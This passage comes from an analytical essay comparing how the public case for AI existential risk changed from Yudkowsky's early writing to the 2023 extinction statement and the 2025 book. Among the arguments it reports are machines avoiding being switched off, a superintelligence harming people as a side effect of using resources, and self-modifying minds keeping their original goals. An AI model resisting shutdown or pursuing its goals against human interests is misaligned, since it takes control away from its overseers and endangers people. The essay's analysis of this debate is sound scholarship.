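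He was most afraid of people who wrongly believed they had made a machine friendly. He retold a story about an army that trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. The network did well on the researchers' photographs but no better than chance for the army. The pictures with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. The story is probably a legend, but it shows how a designer can be sincerely mistaken about what a system has learned.

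Yudkowsky illustrated the speed of an intelligence explosion with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in it led on average to 1.0006 new ones, so 1,000 neutrons would become about 400,000 after 10,000 rounds. With a figure of 0.9994, only two or three would be left. Yudkowsky argued that a tiny improvement in a machine's ability to improve itself could likewise determine whether the process dies out or runs away. Russell also used a chain reaction in his interviews of May 2014, but to make a point about control.

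Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute made the case in a more conventional academic style in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, a chapter in a 2012 Springer volume. They defended three claims: that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, that vastly superhuman AI would then have a good chance of following, and that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value while a controlled one would "benefit humanity enormously". To support the second claim, they listed the advantages of a mind made of software. Nerve signals travel at 75 metres a second at most, whereas a program can be copied and moved to faster hardware. They recommended advancing research that reduces the risk faster than research that increases it, which they called differential intellectual progress.

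### Nine texts compared

In the comparison below, "yes" means that the authors state the idea and rely on it, and "partly" means that they state only part of it or state it without relying on it. The second column covers the orthogonality thesis, the claim that intelligence and goals are independent.

| Text | Intelligence explosion | Goals independent of intelligence | Instrumental goals | Human values hard to specify | Promised benefits | Near-term harms | Demand |
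|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute's mission text, 2004 | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | No | Donors and programmers |
| Yudkowsky's chapter, 2008 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Research on Friendly AI |
| Muehlhauser and Salamon, 2012 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Safety research first |
| The 2014 op-ed | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | More attention and research |
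| Hawking on the BBC, 2014 | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | None |
| Open letter, 2015 | No | No | No | Partly | Yes | No | More research |
| *Human Compatible*, 2019 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Redesign of AI |
| Extinction statement, 2023 | No | No | No | No | No | No | "Global priority" |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little | Little | Worldwide ban |

Some of these judgements are debatable. The 2004 text gets a "partly" for goals because waiting until a good result "has been proven" makes sense only if a bad one is possible. It gets a "partly" for values because "a great deal of work remains to be done" on the theory of Friendliness. Yudkowsky's 2008 remark that a machine could use "atoms" for something else covers one instrumental goal, gaining resources, but not the general rule, which Omohundro published the same year.

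In the 2015 letter, "must do what we want them to do" states an aim without explaining why it is hard to achieve. The research document that came with the letter discusses machines that avoid being switched off, but far more people would have read the letter. Russell gets a "partly" for the intelligence explosion because he allowed that improvements in intelligence might bring "diminishing returns". Yudkowsky and Soares also get a "partly" because their argument requires only a machine much cleverer than people, however it came about. Their chapter "You Don't Get What You Train For" applies the old problem of specifying values to goals that are trained into a machine rather than written down.

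Of the first four ideas, only the intelligence explosion passed intact from the singularitarians to the op-ed and the BBC. The other three explain why a superintelligent machine would do harm. They appear in 2008 and 2012, are almost entirely missing from the three texts of 2014 and 2015, and reappear in 2019.

The choice of texts somewhat exaggerates this gap. Hawking's Reddit answers of October 2015, added as a tenth row, would get a "yes" for instrumental goals and at least a "partly" for goals and values. Russell's reply to Lanier in November 2014 would cover values. The scientists did publish the missing reasons within eighteen months of the op-ed, but in places that would reach far fewer people than Hawking did on the BBC.

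The scientists added near-term harms. None of the three singularitarian texts uses lost jobs or autonomous weapons as an argument, but the op-ed includes both. *Human Compatible* also includes them, along with surveillance. The texts of 2023 and 2025 omit these harms.

The biggest loss from the public case was the plan to build a superintelligence first, which the institute itself had stopped advertising before 2014. By 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues described the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe, with no mention of accelerating anything. In 2011 MIRI, still under its old name, claimed to be a leading organisation for research on AI risks, though it continued to hold out the prospect of "unprecedented well-being". Hawking and his co-authors could therefore hardly have removed the plan themselves. They kept a modest version of the benefits, an end to war, disease and poverty.

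One of Yudkowsky's arguments hardly reached a general audience. On his website he imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi would refuse it, because he does not now want anyone killed. Yudkowsky concludes that a mind able to modify itself precisely will tend to keep the goals it started with, so the goals of the first self-improving machine may determine the future. This is the reason to get the goals right before the intelligence explosion instead of correcting them afterwards. Neither the op-ed nor Hawking's BBC remark contains this argument. Without it, a reader can reasonably ask why a machine clever enough to redesign itself wouldn't improve its morals too.

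### Why the reasons dropped out

Lack of space is the obvious explanation, and for Hawking's sixty words on the BBC it is probably enough.

Neither lack of space nor readers' unfamiliarity with the subject explains why the 2014 op-ed left out the argument that a machine could harm people without hating them. Yudkowsky made that argument in about two dozen words when he wrote that the machine neither hates nor loves you, but could use your atoms. The op-ed's passage about a message from aliens is longer than that. Yudkowsky included a version of the sentence in his 2023 *TIME* article, which was also written for people who had never thought about the subject. Russell, who co-wrote the op-ed, needed only a few paragraphs to make the argument in his reply to Lanier in November 2014.

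The audience matters more. Yudkowsky sent the argument's premises to an economist, Caplan (2016), who posted a point-by-point reply. The first premise was the orthogonality thesis, with the added claim that "moral internalism is false", meaning that a mind can recognise what is right without being moved to do it. Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", but found the rest "sufficiently jargony" that he could not tell whether he agreed. If an economist willing to go through the whole list could not follow the first premise, most newspaper readers probably could not either. Yudkowsky explained the same idea to *TIME*'s readers in ordinary English.

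The arguments had to be explained to the public in plain terms, and few people were doing that in early 2014. Hawking's flooded anthill and Russell's King Midas later did so. It is hard to say how much the venue helped Hawking, because he had ten months between the BBC interview and his Reddit answers to learn more. The questions on Reddit were also better.

Barrett and Keil's experiment suggests another reason why the op-ed could reach the public without stating this premise. Readers who picture a machine as a person will assume it has a motive, such as resentment, and so won't notice that the premise is missing. If this is right, leaving the reasons out barely reduced the warning's publicity, but made it easier to dismiss as science fiction.

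A speaker's prestige matters because most of us go by other people's reactions when we can't judge a subject ourselves. In a February 2011 exchange posted by Open Philanthropy (2011), someone assessing the Singularity Institute told its staff that the more famous people who "ought to know better" mostly ignored its arguments. Many impressive people spoke at its Summits, the assessor added, but few endorsed its mission. The assessor admitted to knowing little about AI and relying on other people's reactions.

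Three years later those reactions had changed, and writers on AI risk used them. *Superintelligence FAQ*, an online introduction to the subject, names Hawking, Gates, Musk and Russell before giving explanations adapted from Bostrom. But when Yudkowsky spoke for himself, in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the interviewer introduced him as a smart person who believes preposterous things, and compared him to a geneticist who believes that Jesus rose from the dead. The headline included "Singularity", a word that Yudkowsky says has acquired "unsavory connotations".

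Prestige does not determine which argument a speaker gives. Hawking was just as famous when he wrote on Reddit as when he spoke to the BBC, but his argument on Reddit was much better. His fame helps explain why people remember the BBC remark, and perhaps why an editor would print an op-ed with a gap in its argument.

### What deep learning changed

The later changes have more to do with the machines. In 2004 the institute assumed that programmers would write a friendly machine's goals into its design, which is why Yudkowsky wanted a formal theory first. In the draft of his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky considered a worse possibility, in which engineers pile up working algorithms but have "no deep understanding of how the combined system works". He said that the people who had expected early neural networks to be intelligent were like alchemists.

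Companies now build their most capable systems in roughly that way, without understanding how they work. Yudkowsky and Soares made this the centre of their 2025 book, which has a chapter called "An Alchemy, Not a Science". When Yudkowsky made the argument in 2006, it described something that might happen, but by 2025 readers could see it happening. He was partly wrong, because engineers got more intelligence than he expected out of neural networks they did not understand. He and his critics now disagree about whether friendliness can come about in the same way.

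Progress in AI is also the best explanation for the harder demands. Yudkowsky reversed his position on a global treaty, which a different venue can't explain. Over much the same period, the Future of Life Institute went from asking for research to asking for a prohibition. The two camps differed in prestige and mostly in audience, so a common cause is more likely. The obvious candidate is that capable systems arrived sooner than most researchers had expected. MIRI also changed its demands because, after a decade of technical research, it no longer expected that research to succeed in time.

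Near-term harms entered the public argument and later dropped out of it for reasons other than deep learning. The 2014 op-ed could draw on a treaty campaign and new work on automation. The 2023 statement was a single sentence, with no room for either topic. Yudkowsky and Soares had a whole book, but seem to have left near-term harms out because they think extinction matters far more.

### A sentence with nothing in it but a conclusion

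The 2023 statement has a "no" in every column except the last, so critics can fairly object that it persuades by its signatures alone. The organisers reply that they wanted to show how many people were worried, not to prove anything. Including an argument would have made that harder, because Good's argument about an intelligence explosion would have put off some signatories and Russell's argument about objectives would have put off others.

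That reply is less convincing as a defence of how politicians used the sentence. Sunak and von der Leyen repeated it as a reason to take extinction seriously, not as news about what researchers thought, so the reasons behind the signatures matter. Someone who fears that terrorists will misuse AI could sign, and would want to restrict access to it. Someone who fears losing control of the AI itself could also sign, but would not be much reassured by a short list of approved users.

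The agreement proved limited. Amodei and Hinton both signed in 2023, but by 2026 Amodei opposed the ban on superintelligence that Hinton had asked for.

Signatures can still be evidence. A patient who hears that hundreds of cardiologists distrust a drug is right to hesitate, even if she could not follow the chemistry, and anyone can check the cardiologists' papers. By 2023 there were also published arguments about AI risk, from Yudkowsky's chapter to *Human Compatible*. But the signatories did not say which ones had convinced them, so sceptics had no particular premise to attack. LeCun had many objections to the argument from instrumental goals, but he could respond to the signatures only by declining to add his own.
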